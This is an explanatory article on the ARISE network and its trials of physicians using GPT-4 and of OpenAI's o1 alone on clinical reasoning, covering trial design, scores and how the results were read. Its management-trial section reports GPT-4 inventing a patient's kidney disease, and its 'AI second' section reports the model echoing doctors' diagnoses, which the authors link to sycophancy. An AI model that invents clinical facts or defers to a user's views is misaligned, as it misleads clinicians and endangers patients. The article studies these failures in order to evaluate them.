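# Adam Rodman, Jonathan Chen, Ethan Goh and the ARISE network for evaluating medical AI

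## The three physicians and the founding of ARISE, 2023–2024

The AI Research and Science Evaluation network, or ARISE, is a group of physicians and researchers at American academic medical centers. They test how well artificial intelligence does clinical work, and how well doctors do it when they can use AI. The network began in 2024. Its leaders are Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Jonathan H. Chen and Ethan Goh of Stanford University. Its main studies concern large language models (LLMs) such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which are AI systems trained on text that answer written questions in prose.

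Rodman is a general internist and an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School. He is also a historian of medicine, particularly interested in how diagnostic thinking developed, and he hosts *Bedside Rounds*, a podcast of the American College of Physicians. He directs AI programs at the Carl J. Shapiro Institute, the center for education and research at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital.

Chen is a physician with a doctorate and a background in computer science. According to his ARISE Network biography, he founded a company to turn his graduate work into an AI system that students around the world now use. He leads a research group at Stanford in clinical informatics, the study of how medicine records and uses its data, and still sees patients.

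Goh earned his medical degree at Imperial College London. Before Stanford, he practiced internal medicine, founded a startup and worked as a technology consultant, with partners that included Google, OpenAI and Britain's National Health Service. Since then he has specialized in organizing grant-funded studies of LLMs across several hospitals, and he is the network's executive director.

### The problem in 2023

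By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could pass multiple-choice tests modeled on the US medical licensing examination. Passing such tests is weak evidence of clinical ability, because the right answer is listed among the options and the question writer has already chosen which facts to include. Rodman's and Chen's groups each tried a harder test.

In Boston, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman tested GPT-4 on 70 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, famously difficult cases with a confirmed final diagnosis (*Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, 2023). The model's first choice was right in 39% of them, and its list of about nine possibilities contained the right answer in 64%. At Stanford, Strong, DiGiammarino and colleagues, with Chen as last author, tested GPT-4 on 14 cases from the medical school's final examinations, where students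 write out their answers (*Chatbot vs Medical Student Performance on Free-Response Clinical Reasoning Examinations*, 2023). It scored slightly higher than first- and second-year students had. The researchers first had to reword some questions because the chatbot misunderstood technical terms such as "illness script" (a summary of a disease's typical features).

A second Boston study, with Rodman as corresponding author, compared GPT-4 with practicing doctors. HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) reported that the model outperformed the doctors on standards developed for judging physicians. But MDedge reported that 13.8% of the model's responses contained incorrect reasoning, compared with 12.5% for attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) and 2.8% for residents (doctors still in specialty training).

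None of these studies tested doctors using the model, although hospitals were introducing it for doctors to use, often with little or no staff training. Chen's side had some experience testing clinicians with software, and the network's publications include a randomized trial in which clinicians worked through simulated cases using OrderRex, a recommender system. Such trials were largely missing for LLMs. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the report of the collaboration's first GPT-4 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) wrote that it was unknown whether these tools improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. They also criticized the field's reliance on licensing questions and published case conferences, which they thought had limited clinical use. Rodman was a coauthor, so the criticism applied to his own study from the year before, though he and his coauthors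 on that study had already called the conferences puzzles and asked for tests on data from real patients.

*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and 5% used real patient data.

### Why three comparisons

The network's stated mission is to help health care adopt new AI technology by evaluating it rigorously. For these evaluations, it advertises a three-arm trial that compares AI alone, doctors with AI, and doctors alone.

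An invented example shows why all three matter. Doctors working alone get six cases out of ten right, and doctors with a chatbot get seven, so the chatbot seems to help a little. What the hospital should do next depends on how the chatbot does alone. If it gets nine right, it had good answers that the doctors ignored or never asked for, and the hospital should work on training and on how doctors and the chatbot interact. If it gets five right, the doctors were already catching many of its mistakes, and the hospital needs a better chatbot. Without the result for doctors working alone, nobody could tell whether seven is an improvement.

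In the first trials, a researcher tested the AI alone by pasting each case into the model with a prompt the team had refined beforehand, while the doctors in the AI group wrote their own prompts with little or no instruction. A gap between the two arms may therefore reflect either the quality of the prompt or the presence of a doctor.

### How the trials measure reasoning

*Randomization* means that doctors are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. If they chose for themselves, the keen and technically confident ones might all end up in one group, and a difference in scores could come from those traits rather than from the tool. Random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly between the groups, and more evenly in larger groups.

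*Blinded grading* means that graders do not know which group wrote each answer, so a grader who distrusts chatbots cannot knowingly mark down their users. Blinding is imperfect here because LLMs tend to write more than doctors, and an experienced grader may guess which group an answer came from.

The graders work from a *rubric*, a scoring sheet that experts draw up for each case. Strong and colleagues printed part of one for a 32-year-old man with HIV who has a headache, fever and confusion. The task is to summarize the case in at most 200 words. A student earns one point for mentioning the HIV infection, one for each of the three symptoms, one for the normal head scan, and two for naming an infection of the central nervous system as the leading diagnosis, with 12 points available in all. A summary over 200 words loses two points. Without that penalty, a rubric can reward a writer just for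 including more. GPT-4 scored 10 out of 12, losing two points for length.

Even with a rubric, the two main scorers in the study of case conferences gave the same mark only 66% of the time, and Rodman settled the disagreements.

A *95% confidence interval* shows how precisely a study has measured something. Strong and colleagues put GPT-4's lead over the students at 4.2 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 7.8. Loosely, the data are compatible with a true lead anywhere in that range. (Strictly, if researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.) The whole interval is above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

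An interval that includes zero is easy to misread as proof that there is no difference. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about the 2024 diagnosis trial, whose interval was consistent with a modest benefit from GPT-4 but not a large one.

The trials also separate two kinds of thinking. *Diagnostic reasoning* is working out what is wrong with the patient, and which findings speak for or against each possibility. It often has one right answer. *Management reasoning* is deciding what to do next, and there several answers may be acceptable, each with its own risks. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, take the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimeter nodule in the upper lung. Any doctor should know that it may well be cancer. The right next step still depends on the patient:

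- an immediate biopsy, if the patient is unlikely to come back
- a scheduled outpatient biopsy, if the health system can make sure that it happens
- a PET scan, if the patient is reluctant to have an invasive procedure
- repeat scans over time, if the patient has a limited life expectancy

A grader cannot check a management answer against a pathology report, so for each case the researchers brought together five people, including two specialists in the relevant field, to agree on which answers deserved credit. The scores depend on that panel's judgment more than diagnostic scores do.

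### The network

ARISE has four sites. Chen leads the one at Stanford and Rodman the one at Beth Israel Deaconess. Andrew Parsons leads the University of Virginia site. He oversees the teaching and assessment of clinical skills at the university's medical school, and his research focuses on management reasoning. Andrew Olson, a professor of medicine and pediatrics, leads the University of Minnesota site and studies diagnostic reasoning and how teams reach diagnoses. Three of the four leads study how doctors think, which helps explain why the network's trials grade a doctor's reasoning and not just the final answer.

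The network names 25 founding members, about two thirds of them at Stanford. All but three are physicians, many of them hospitalists, who look after patients on the wards. The other physicians include a gastroenterologist, a hematologist and a specialist in children's infections. The non-physicians include Yingjie Weng, a biostatistician, and Laura Holdsworth, who studies how health services adopt new practices. Two members are named David Wu. One, a dermatology resident at Harvard, is the first author of NOHARM, the network's later benchmark of potential harm from AI advice. The other is a radiation oncology resident at Stanford.

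Grants to particular researchers and projects fund most of this work. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026), Goh, Rodman and Chen all declare funding from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. They also report support from the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, in Chen's case for work on AI in medical education, and from two federal agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). Stanford added small seed grants for new research through its Bio-X and RAISE Health programs.

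The ARPA-H award is the most relevant to the network's purpose. ARPA-H's *PACT* (Physician-AI Collaboration Teaming) project will build a benchmark from the electronic health records of Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess. The plan covers 12 high-risk mental tasks in primary care and emergency departments, with about 12,000 cases, compared with six and five in the two GPT-4 trials. Each case will call for a single decision, an open-ended answer or a conversation over several turns. The agency compares the benchmark to a flight simulator.

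### Which studies count as ARISE studies

The network's page lists 15 publications, but the list is best read as a bibliography of the members' work. It includes the 2023 papers on case conferences and medical students, which appeared before the network did, as well as a study of ultrasound imaging and a handbook chapter on AI in health care. An earlier version of the page, under the name ARiSE Healthcare Network, listed 13 publications, without the GPT-4 management trial or a comparison of AI with clinicians at estimating the probability of a diagnosis. Recruitment material is equally unclear about which studies are the network's. A sign-up form from Stanford BMIR & ARISE Network (BMIR is Stanford's biomedical informatics research center) advertises paid research work and co-authorship by citing "previous studies" in *Nature Medicine* and *JAMA*.

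Both GPT-4 trials began before ARISE's founding year. Goh and colleagues enrolled all the doctors for the diagnosis trial between November 29 and December 29, 2023. The management trial started a day after the diagnosis trial did and ran until April 21, 2024. Neither paper lists ARISE as an affiliation for any author, but the trials and the network involve largely the same people. Both trials recruited at Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and Virginia, all four site leads are authors on both papers, and 11 of the diagnosis trial's 16 authors are now founding members of ARISE. The trials probably led to the network, which then adopted them. They can reasonably be called ARISE's founding trials, as long as this isn't taken to mean that ARISE commissioned them.

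Later work is more closely tied to ARISE. NOHARM does not list ARISE as an affiliation either, but it thanks ARISE members for helpful discussions, its code is published under the ARISE name, and its leaderboard is on the ARISE website. In January 2026, ARISE published *The State of Clinical AI*, a survey of the previous year's research, in its own name. By then Handler was describing ARISE as a Stanford-Harvard research network.

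In medical papers, the first author has usually done the most work and the last has usually supervised it. Goh is first author of both GPT-4 trials, while Chen is last author of the diagnosis trial and Rodman of the management trial. For the diagnosis trial, Goh and Chen sat on the panel of four that chose the cases, and Rodman was one of the three main scorers. For the management trial, Rodman helped write the cases and again graded answers, while Goh and a colleague sorted the questions by the kind of reasoning they required. The three are joint senior authors of NOHARM. Wu and colleagues credit all three with supervising that study and drafting the paper, but only Goh and Chen with helping to conceive it.

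## The first randomized trials of doctors using GPT-4, 2023–2025

In the collaboration's two trials, doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as doctors without it on diagnosis but higher on management. Newer models have long since superseded GPT-4, so these scores are out of date.

The group had run one earlier randomized study of GPT-4. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor with chest pain, asked for their decisions, and then asked them to reconsider after seeing advice that GPT-4 had already generated. In the two later trials, doctors had to question the chatbot themselves.

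### The diagnosis trial

For this trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2024, Goh and colleagues recruited 26 attending physicians and 24 residents, most of them in internal medicine. Fourteen of the 50 had used an LLM at most once. All participants could use conventional resources such as Google or UpToDate (an online reference work for clinicians), and half could also use GPT-4. They had one hour for up to six cases and were told to put quality ahead of finishing them all.

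The cases came from a set of 105, based on real patients, that researchers have used since the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody had published them, so the answers should not have been in GPT-4's training data. The team avoided easy cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced terms that would give the diagnosis away, such as changing "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash.

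*AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a *New York Times* report syndicated in The Star, describes the one case the researchers released as an illustration. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain started a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. He feels feverish and tired, and blood tests show new anemia and a buildup of kidney waste products. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which shards of cholesterol break off from an artery wall and block blood vessels.

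Doctors recorded their reasoning in a *structured reflection grid*. Structured reflection is a technique from medical education that makes doctors consider the evidence on both sides of a diagnosis before they commit to it. Goh and colleagues turned it into a test by scoring the grid itself:

- three possible diagnoses, worth 1 point each if plausible (3 points)
- the findings that support each diagnosis, worth up to 2 points per diagnosis (6 points)
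- the findings that count against each diagnosis, including expected ones that are absent, also worth up to 2 points per diagnosis (6 points)
- a final diagnosis, worth 2 points for the best answer and 1 for a plausible or insufficiently specific one (2 points)
- up to three next steps, such as further tests (2 points)

That makes 19 points, and *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which reused the cases and the grid for a later trial, also describes it as a 19-point scale. Twelve points are for findings and only two are for the final diagnosis, so a doctor who got the final diagnosis completely wrong could still score 17.

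The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the researchers estimated a gain of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. That gain is about 0.4 points on the 19-point grid, less than the credit for a single partly correct finding.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Goh and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of 8 percentage points, or 1.5 points on the grid. Two secondary results favored GPT-4, but both intervals included no difference. Doctors with the chatbot had 1.9 times the odds of reaching an at least partly correct final diagnosis (interval 0.9 to 4.0), and they spent an estimated 82 seconds less on each case (interval from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more).

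### Did AI alone beat doctors with AI?

The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 with no doctor involved. Its median score was 92%, or 17.5 out of 19 points. GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, with an interval from 2 to 30. That difference is about 3 points on the grid, enough to turn a wrong final diagnosis into the best one and add another plausible possibility to the list.

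This result made the headlines. Rodman had expected the chatbot to help doctors, and told the *New York Times* "I was shocked."

"AI beats doctors with AI" accurately describes the scores, but it is much weaker as a claim about who is better at diagnosis. The AI-alone comparison was a secondary analysis based on only 18 answers from a single model (three runs of six cases), which is partly why the interval is so wide. The AI-alone runs also used the team's refined prompt, while the doctors wrote their own under time pressure. The scoring grid may also have favored GPT-4, since most of the points are for spelling out evidence. A doctor who recognizes the disease but writes down only two of the reasons misses points that a chatbot gets by listing them all.

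The cases also left out much of a doctor's work, because clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients and decided which facts to write down. Goh and colleagues warned against taking the result as support for using LLMs to diagnose patients without a physician's oversight. The result does suggest that GPT-4 alone could produce better grid answers than the doctors submitted, even when the doctors had access to it.

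### Why the doctors gained so little

One explanation is poor prompting. Chen read the chat logs and told the *New York Times* that doctors were using GPT-4 like a search engine, asking, for example, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction of them realized they could paste in the whole case and ask for a complete answer. The trial's figures are compatible with this explanation but too imprecise to support it. Doctors who used LLMs more than once a month gained 5 percentage points from GPT-4 (interval −7 to 16), and the rest gained nothing.

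Rodman, who also read the logs, emphasized that doctors dismissed the chatbot when it disagreed with them. Laura Zwaan, a diagnostic error researcher in Rotterdam who was not involved in the trial, found this unsurprising because people tend to be overconfident when they think they are right.

The trial tested neither explanation. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, José Daniel Sánchez describes the general idea, that the problem lay in how doctors and the chatbot interacted, as a hypothesis.

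Members of the collaboration later tested part of the prompting explanation. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, went through the chat logs of both GPT-4 trials and sorted 253 completed cases by how much of the case the doctor had entered. Some doctors pasted in everything, some pasted selected parts, some wrote their own summary, and some typed short queries. No approach was associated with better results, although the researchers had expected more information to lead to higher scores. The two most common approaches were typing short queries and pasting in the whole case, even though Chen's impression was that few doctors had thought of pasting in the whole case.

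This is evidence against the simplest version of the prompting explanation, but doesn't refute it. The doctors chose their own approach, and may have pasted in the whole case when they were stuck. Siden and colleagues also could not reliably classify what the doctors had asked GPT-4 to do with the information, and did not check whether its replies were right. Testing Rodman's explanation would require finding the cases in which GPT-4 gave a better answer than the doctor's and counting how often the doctor rejected it.

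### The management trial

In the second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to the same two conditions, 46 in each. The doctors had an hour for up to five cases, adapted from a podcast series about decisions with no clear right answer. They saw each case in stages and could not change an answer once new information arrived.

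A single case could include several types of question. For the lung nodule, asking for a list of what it might be tests diagnosis, asking which risk factors make cancer more likely tests factual recall, and asking what to do about it tests management. Because the management answer depends on the patient, the expert panels gave credit for any answer they considered reasonable, and for naming the circumstances that should guide the decision.

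Goh and colleagues published one complete case and its 23-point rubric in the trial's supplement. A 72-year-old woman is recovering from emergency gallbladder surgery when a monitor detects short bursts of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. On the fourth day she has an episode that lasts two hours. The question is whether she should start a full dose of blood thinners.

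Recommending treatment earns only two of the question's nine points. Mentioning the patient's preferences earns two more, a standard score for stroke risk earns another two, and other relevant factors, such as her risk of bleeding, earn up to three. A doctor who decided against treatment could still get seven. One doctor who did so, because of the recent surgery and the short episodes, got just 8 of the 23 points for the whole case, having listed little more than her medical history and activity level as factors. The doctor in the high-scoring example, who got 21 points, started treatment and discussed her bleeding risk, her willingness to take the drug and whether she could pay for it.

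GPT-4's printed answer to the same case gave no definite recommendation on blood thinners, although the prompt included an instruction to answer yes-or-no questions directly. The answer then referred to the woman's stage 2 kidney disease, which appears nowhere in the case, and the rubric has no deduction for an invented fact.

| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 | 92 |
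| Cases in one hour | up to 6 | up to 5 |
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% (median) | 35.7% (mean) |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% (median) | 43.0% (mean) |
| Adjusted gain, in percentage points | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% (median) | 43.7% (mean) |
| Adjusted time per case with GPT-4 | 82 seconds less (195 less to 31 more) | 119 seconds more (17 to 221 more) |

A gain of 6.5 percentage points would be about one and a half points on the atrial fibrillation case. The rubrics list far more reasonable answers than one person is likely to write down, and Goh and colleagues set no pass mark, so the low scores do not mean that the doctors failed.

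This time GPT-4 alone did no better than doctors using it, but the estimate is imprecise. The doctors could plausibly have scored anywhere from 9 percentage points below the model to 7 above it.

### Longer answers and possible harm

When the researchers first posted the management trial as a preprint in August 2024, they raised an awkward possibility. LLMs write at length, and wrong answers lost no points, so doctors with GPT-4 might have scored higher just by writing more. For the journal version they ran the numbers again with adjustments:

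- for time spent on the case, the gain fell from 6.5 to 5.4 percentage points
- for the length of the answer, it fell to 3.7
- for both together, it fell to 3.3, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.1

So about half of the gain went along with longer answers and extra time. What remains is still distinguishable from zero, but only just.

The length-adjusted figure of 3.3 is not a reliable estimate of the true effect. If GPT-4 reminds a doctor to check the patient's thyroid and the doctor adds a sentence about it, the answer becomes longer and better, and the adjustment removes some of that real improvement. On the other hand, a character count is a crude way to detect padding. The researchers also chose these analyses after seeing the main result.

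Because the rubric had no deductions, it could not show whether the advice was dangerous, so Rodman rated every response for potential harm in a blinded review. He rated 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it as able to cause severe harm or death. The likelihood of harm was high in 4.2% of responses with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, and medium in 8.5% and 11.4%. Goh and colleagues concluded that there was little to no difference. Yet Mitchell (2025) wrote in the hospital's press release, in *Better Together*, that doctors with chatbots had "made safer decisions." The ratings do not support that claim, and they came from a single reviewer in an exploratory analysis.

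### Why the results differed

The contrast may be partly chance. The management trial's gain of 6.5 percentage points lies inside the diagnosis trial's interval of −4 to 8. The two gains differ by 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 12 if the trials are independent. This comparison is rough because the trials used different scoring rubrics, but it gives no firm evidence that GPT-4 helped more in one trial than in the other.

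In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues suggest other possibilities: the task, the information available, the scoring, and how doctors interacted with the model.

In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 gained more on diagnostic questions (12.1 percentage points, interval 3.1 to 21.0) than on management questions (6.1 points, interval 2.5 to 9.7). This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 helps with management but not with diagnosis. Doctors whom Siden and colleagues interviewed after they had tried sample cases generally disliked GPT-4's management advice, finding it too broad and poorly fitted to the particular patient.

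Scoring is a more plausible explanation, because the management trial gave doctors more room to earn points by adding material. Wrong answers lost no points in either trial. Doctors in the diagnosis trial filled in a fixed grid and scored 74% without help, while doctors in the management trial answered open questions graded against long lists of creditable points and scored 36% without help. A chatbot that suggests a few more considerations can therefore add more in the management trial. After the adjustment for length, the management gain of 3.7 points is not far from the diagnosis trial's 2. But GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the diagnosis grid, so doctors had room to improve there too, and scoring can't be the whole explanation.

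Doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case in the management trial, but in the diagnosis trial they were, if anything, quicker. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the chatbot worked as a "time out" that led doctors to consider the patient's circumstances. Barone and colleagues note that the extra minutes could equally reflect the burden of checking what the model had written. Across the management trial, each additional minute was associated with a score only 0.6 percentage points higher, so two minutes would account for little of the gain. Goh and colleagues propose adding a group of doctors who would stop and reconsider each case without an LLM, to separate the effect of the pause from that of the advice.

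## New ways of consulting AI, and tests of the model alone, 2024–2026

In the diagnosis trial, doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4, which scored far higher by itself. The collaboration's next trial tested whether a better-designed way of consulting AI would help doctors more. Members of the group also tested a newer model without a doctor, first on written cases and then on the records of real emergency patients.

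### AI before or after the doctor

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Everett and colleagues gave 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, the same six cases and 19-point grid as in the diagnosis trial. The researchers wrote a detailed system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that took GPT-4 through each case in a fixed sequence. They did not retrain the model. GPT-4 gave its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's, then drew up a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique of each. The doctor could discuss the case with the model before submitting a final answer.

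Everett and colleagues compared two orders of consultation:

- AI first: 27 doctors pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before answering
- AI second: 43 doctors answered using conventional resources, then pasted in the case along with their answers, read the model's response and could revise

The average score was 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% with conventional resources alone. The trial did not settle which order is better. The two differed by 3 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 8, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10.

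No separate group worked without AI, so the 75% baseline is the average of the AI-second doctors' first answers, before they consulted the model. Their gain of 6.8 points includes any improvement they would have made just by going back over the case. The AI-first gain of 9.9 points (interval 4.7 to 15) does not have this problem, because it compares different doctors, assigned at random. But both gains would be overstated if the AI-second doctors put less effort into a first answer they could revise later. Doctors without GPT-4 in the earlier trial scored 74% on the same cases, which suggests that this effect was not large.

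Listing evidence earns most of the points on the grid, but the gain also extended to the final diagnosis and next steps. Everett and colleagues looked separately at the four points for this part. After the AI-second doctors consulted the model, their scores on it rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and most of the falls were by a single point.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), gives the score for AI alone as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, as does the preprint. The paper also reports a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably the rounded median and the 87% the mean. The mean is the better figure to compare with the doctors' scores, which are also means. On that basis, the AI-first doctors came within 2 points of the model but did not beat it.

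### A second opinion influenced by the first

The model had instructions to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but its analysis probably wasn't independent. AI-second doctors pasted in the case and their answers together, and an LLM's output can depend on any text it receives, including text it has instructions to set aside.

Everett and colleagues checked 29 AI-second cases and found that the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of them, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the model had not seen a doctor's answers. They connect this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. The analysis was small and unplanned, and a model can list a doctor's diagnosis to criticize it. But a second opinion that repeats the first is less likely to catch a mistake. One obvious remedy is to show the model the doctor's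 answers only after it has produced its own.

The system also left out the comparison table in 10% of AI-second cases. For one doctor, it labeled a patient's temperature of 99.6°F a fever, then corrected this when the doctor objected.

### Did the design make the difference?

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the diagnosis trial to the way they tailored GPT-4 for collaboration, since the cases, the scoring and the score of the model working alone were much the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the doctors also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial, and each session now began with a live demonstration of how to paste in the whole case. A third group, given the same demonstration but an ordinary chatbot, would have shown how much the special instructions added. Chance may also have contributed, because the AI-second gain of 6.8 points lies inside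 the earlier trial's interval of −4 to 8.

Even with better-designed ways of consulting AI, doctors have not always matched AI alone. In a trial on kidney disease, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), doctors with AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The doctors with AI saw the model's suggestions in a fixed format, so poor prompting is unlikely to explain why they did worse than it did.

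### The chest-pain trial

Rodman explained the result of the diagnosis trial by saying that doctors dismissed the chatbot when it disagreed with them. The group's earlier chest-pain experiment is evidence that doctors don't always do this. Goh, Bunning and colleagues published its final results in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025). Goh and Chen are authors, but Rodman is not.

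The doctors watched an actor describe feeling tired and short of breath after a walk, then answered four multiple-choice questions. They could revise their first two answers after reading GPT-4's prepared advice, and the other two after questioning the chatbot themselves.

Scores rose by 18 percentage points, or about 0.7 of a question out of four. This is a net gain, and some doctors may have switched from right to wrong answers, because Goh and colleagues report accuracy but not how often doctors changed their answers. Many of the gains came on the first question, which asked how to manage the patient. Only 12% of doctors initially chose the correct answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Most wanted an urgent stress test within two or three days.

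Half of the doctors saw a white male actor and half saw a Black female actor, who read the same script. With AI advice, scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, so the gap between the groups barely changed. It is unclear why doctors did better with the woman, because the actors differed in both race and sex and their performances may have differed too. One case and 50 doctors are too few to show that AI advice is generally free of bias.

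Changing an answer on ChatGPT's advice helps only when the advice is good, and the advice varied. When the researchers repeated the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department.

### The o1 study: written cases

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a *reasoning model*, which is an LLM that works through a problem step by step before it answers. That December, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model did better than doctors. The final version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* on April 30, 2026. Its senior authors are Chen, Rodman and Arjun Manrai, who works on biomedical informatics at Harvard. Goh is a coauthor.

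Five of the six experiments used written cases. Most of these cases came from earlier studies, including both GPT-4 trials, so the researchers could compare the new model's scores with existing ones.

| Cases and measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 alone | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 published case conferences: right or very close diagnosis on the list | 88.6% | 72.9% | not compared on this set |
| 20 teaching cases in four stages: perfect score for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (attendings), 16 of 72 (residents) |
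| Five cases from the management trial: median score | 89% | 42% | 34% (41% with GPT-4) |
| Six cases from the diagnosis trial: median score | 97% | 92% | 74% (76% with GPT-4) |

In the remaining experiment, the model estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. It did about as well as GPT-4 overall. The estimates of the 553 clinicians in an earlier study varied much more.

The journal had published its case conferences, so the model might have seen some of the answers in training. Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on conferences from before and after its training data ended. It scored 80% on the earlier ones and 74% on the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The diagnosis trial's unpublished cases avoid this problem, but GPT-4 had already scored so high on them that there was little room to improve.

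The most striking result was on the management cases, where o1-preview scored 48 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources (interval 38 to 59). GPT-4 had done no better on these cases than doctors using it. The o1-preview comparison is imperfect because new graders marked the model's answers, the doctors had worked under a time limit, and the rubrics favor long answers. These factors could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

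### The o1 study: emergency patients

The sixth experiment avoided several of these problems, because the doctors and the models answered the same new cases and the same graders marked them all. The researchers randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. As Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, reported for *Fortune*, they did not clean up the records. They tested three points in each patient's care, using only the information available at the time:

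- triage on arrival, when the record might hold only vital signs, basic demographic details and a few words from staff
- the first evaluation by an emergency doctor
- admission to a ward or intensive care

At each point, two attending physicians in internal medicine and two OpenAI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close. The blinding worked well. When asked whether each list came from a person or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

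| Right or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First evaluation by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, that is 51 patients for o1, and 42 and 38 for the two doctors. Any of the five diagnoses could count, so the percentages don't show how often a single best guess was correct. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission. The scores also depend on the judgment of two graders, who gave the same mark only 54% of the time.

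Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), an NPR report, describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after improving at first. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model found a history of lupus in the record and suggested that lupus had inflamed the heart, which was correct.

The experiment did not affect anyone's treatment, so it could not show whether an emergency doctor who saw the model's list would have acted differently, or whether the patient would have benefited.

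### Was the performance "superhuman"?

In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment." The *Science* version has a new title and no longer uses the word "superhuman." It also adds the limitation that o1 did not always clearly improve on earlier models.

The claim about "every experiment" was wrong even on the preprint's own figures. On the diagnosis trial's cases, the model led doctors with conventional resources by 20 percentage points, but the interval ran from just below zero to 41. On the teaching cases, it did not significantly outperform doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss. The *Science* abstract still includes the claim that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments, which is too strong if it means a clear lead on every measure.

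"Superhuman" also suggests that the model is better than the best doctors. The study compared it with hundreds of physicians, but nearly all had answered written cases in earlier research, and only two took part in the emergency experiment. The emergency result is good evidence that o1 could produce better lists than those two from the same text, but weaker evidence about doctors in general.

In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in You Can Know Things, emergency physician Kristen Panthagani objected to the headlines. She called the result impressive but pointed out that the study compared the AI with internists, not emergency doctors. Emergency doctors work with limited information every day and so might have done better at triage, but the study did not test this.

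Diagnosis is also only part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues, who call their experiment a proof of concept, acknowledge in *Science* that emergency decisions often concern how urgently a patient needs care, where the patient should go next and what to do immediately. A doctor who doesn't know why a patient has chest pain may still be right to order an electrocardiogram at once and keep the patient in the hospital, but a score for the list of diagnoses doesn't measure those decisions.

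The model and the comparison doctors worked only from text, while a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is struggling to breathe or hear that they are confused. So the experiment compared o1 with doctors reading a chart, not with the doctors who treated the patients.

### How Rodman and others read the result

Angelo reported that Rodman had expected the emergency experiment to be fun but not to work very well. Afterwards, Rodman told NPR that the main conclusion was that the model worked with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department." But he doubted that it would have done as well with the far longer records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

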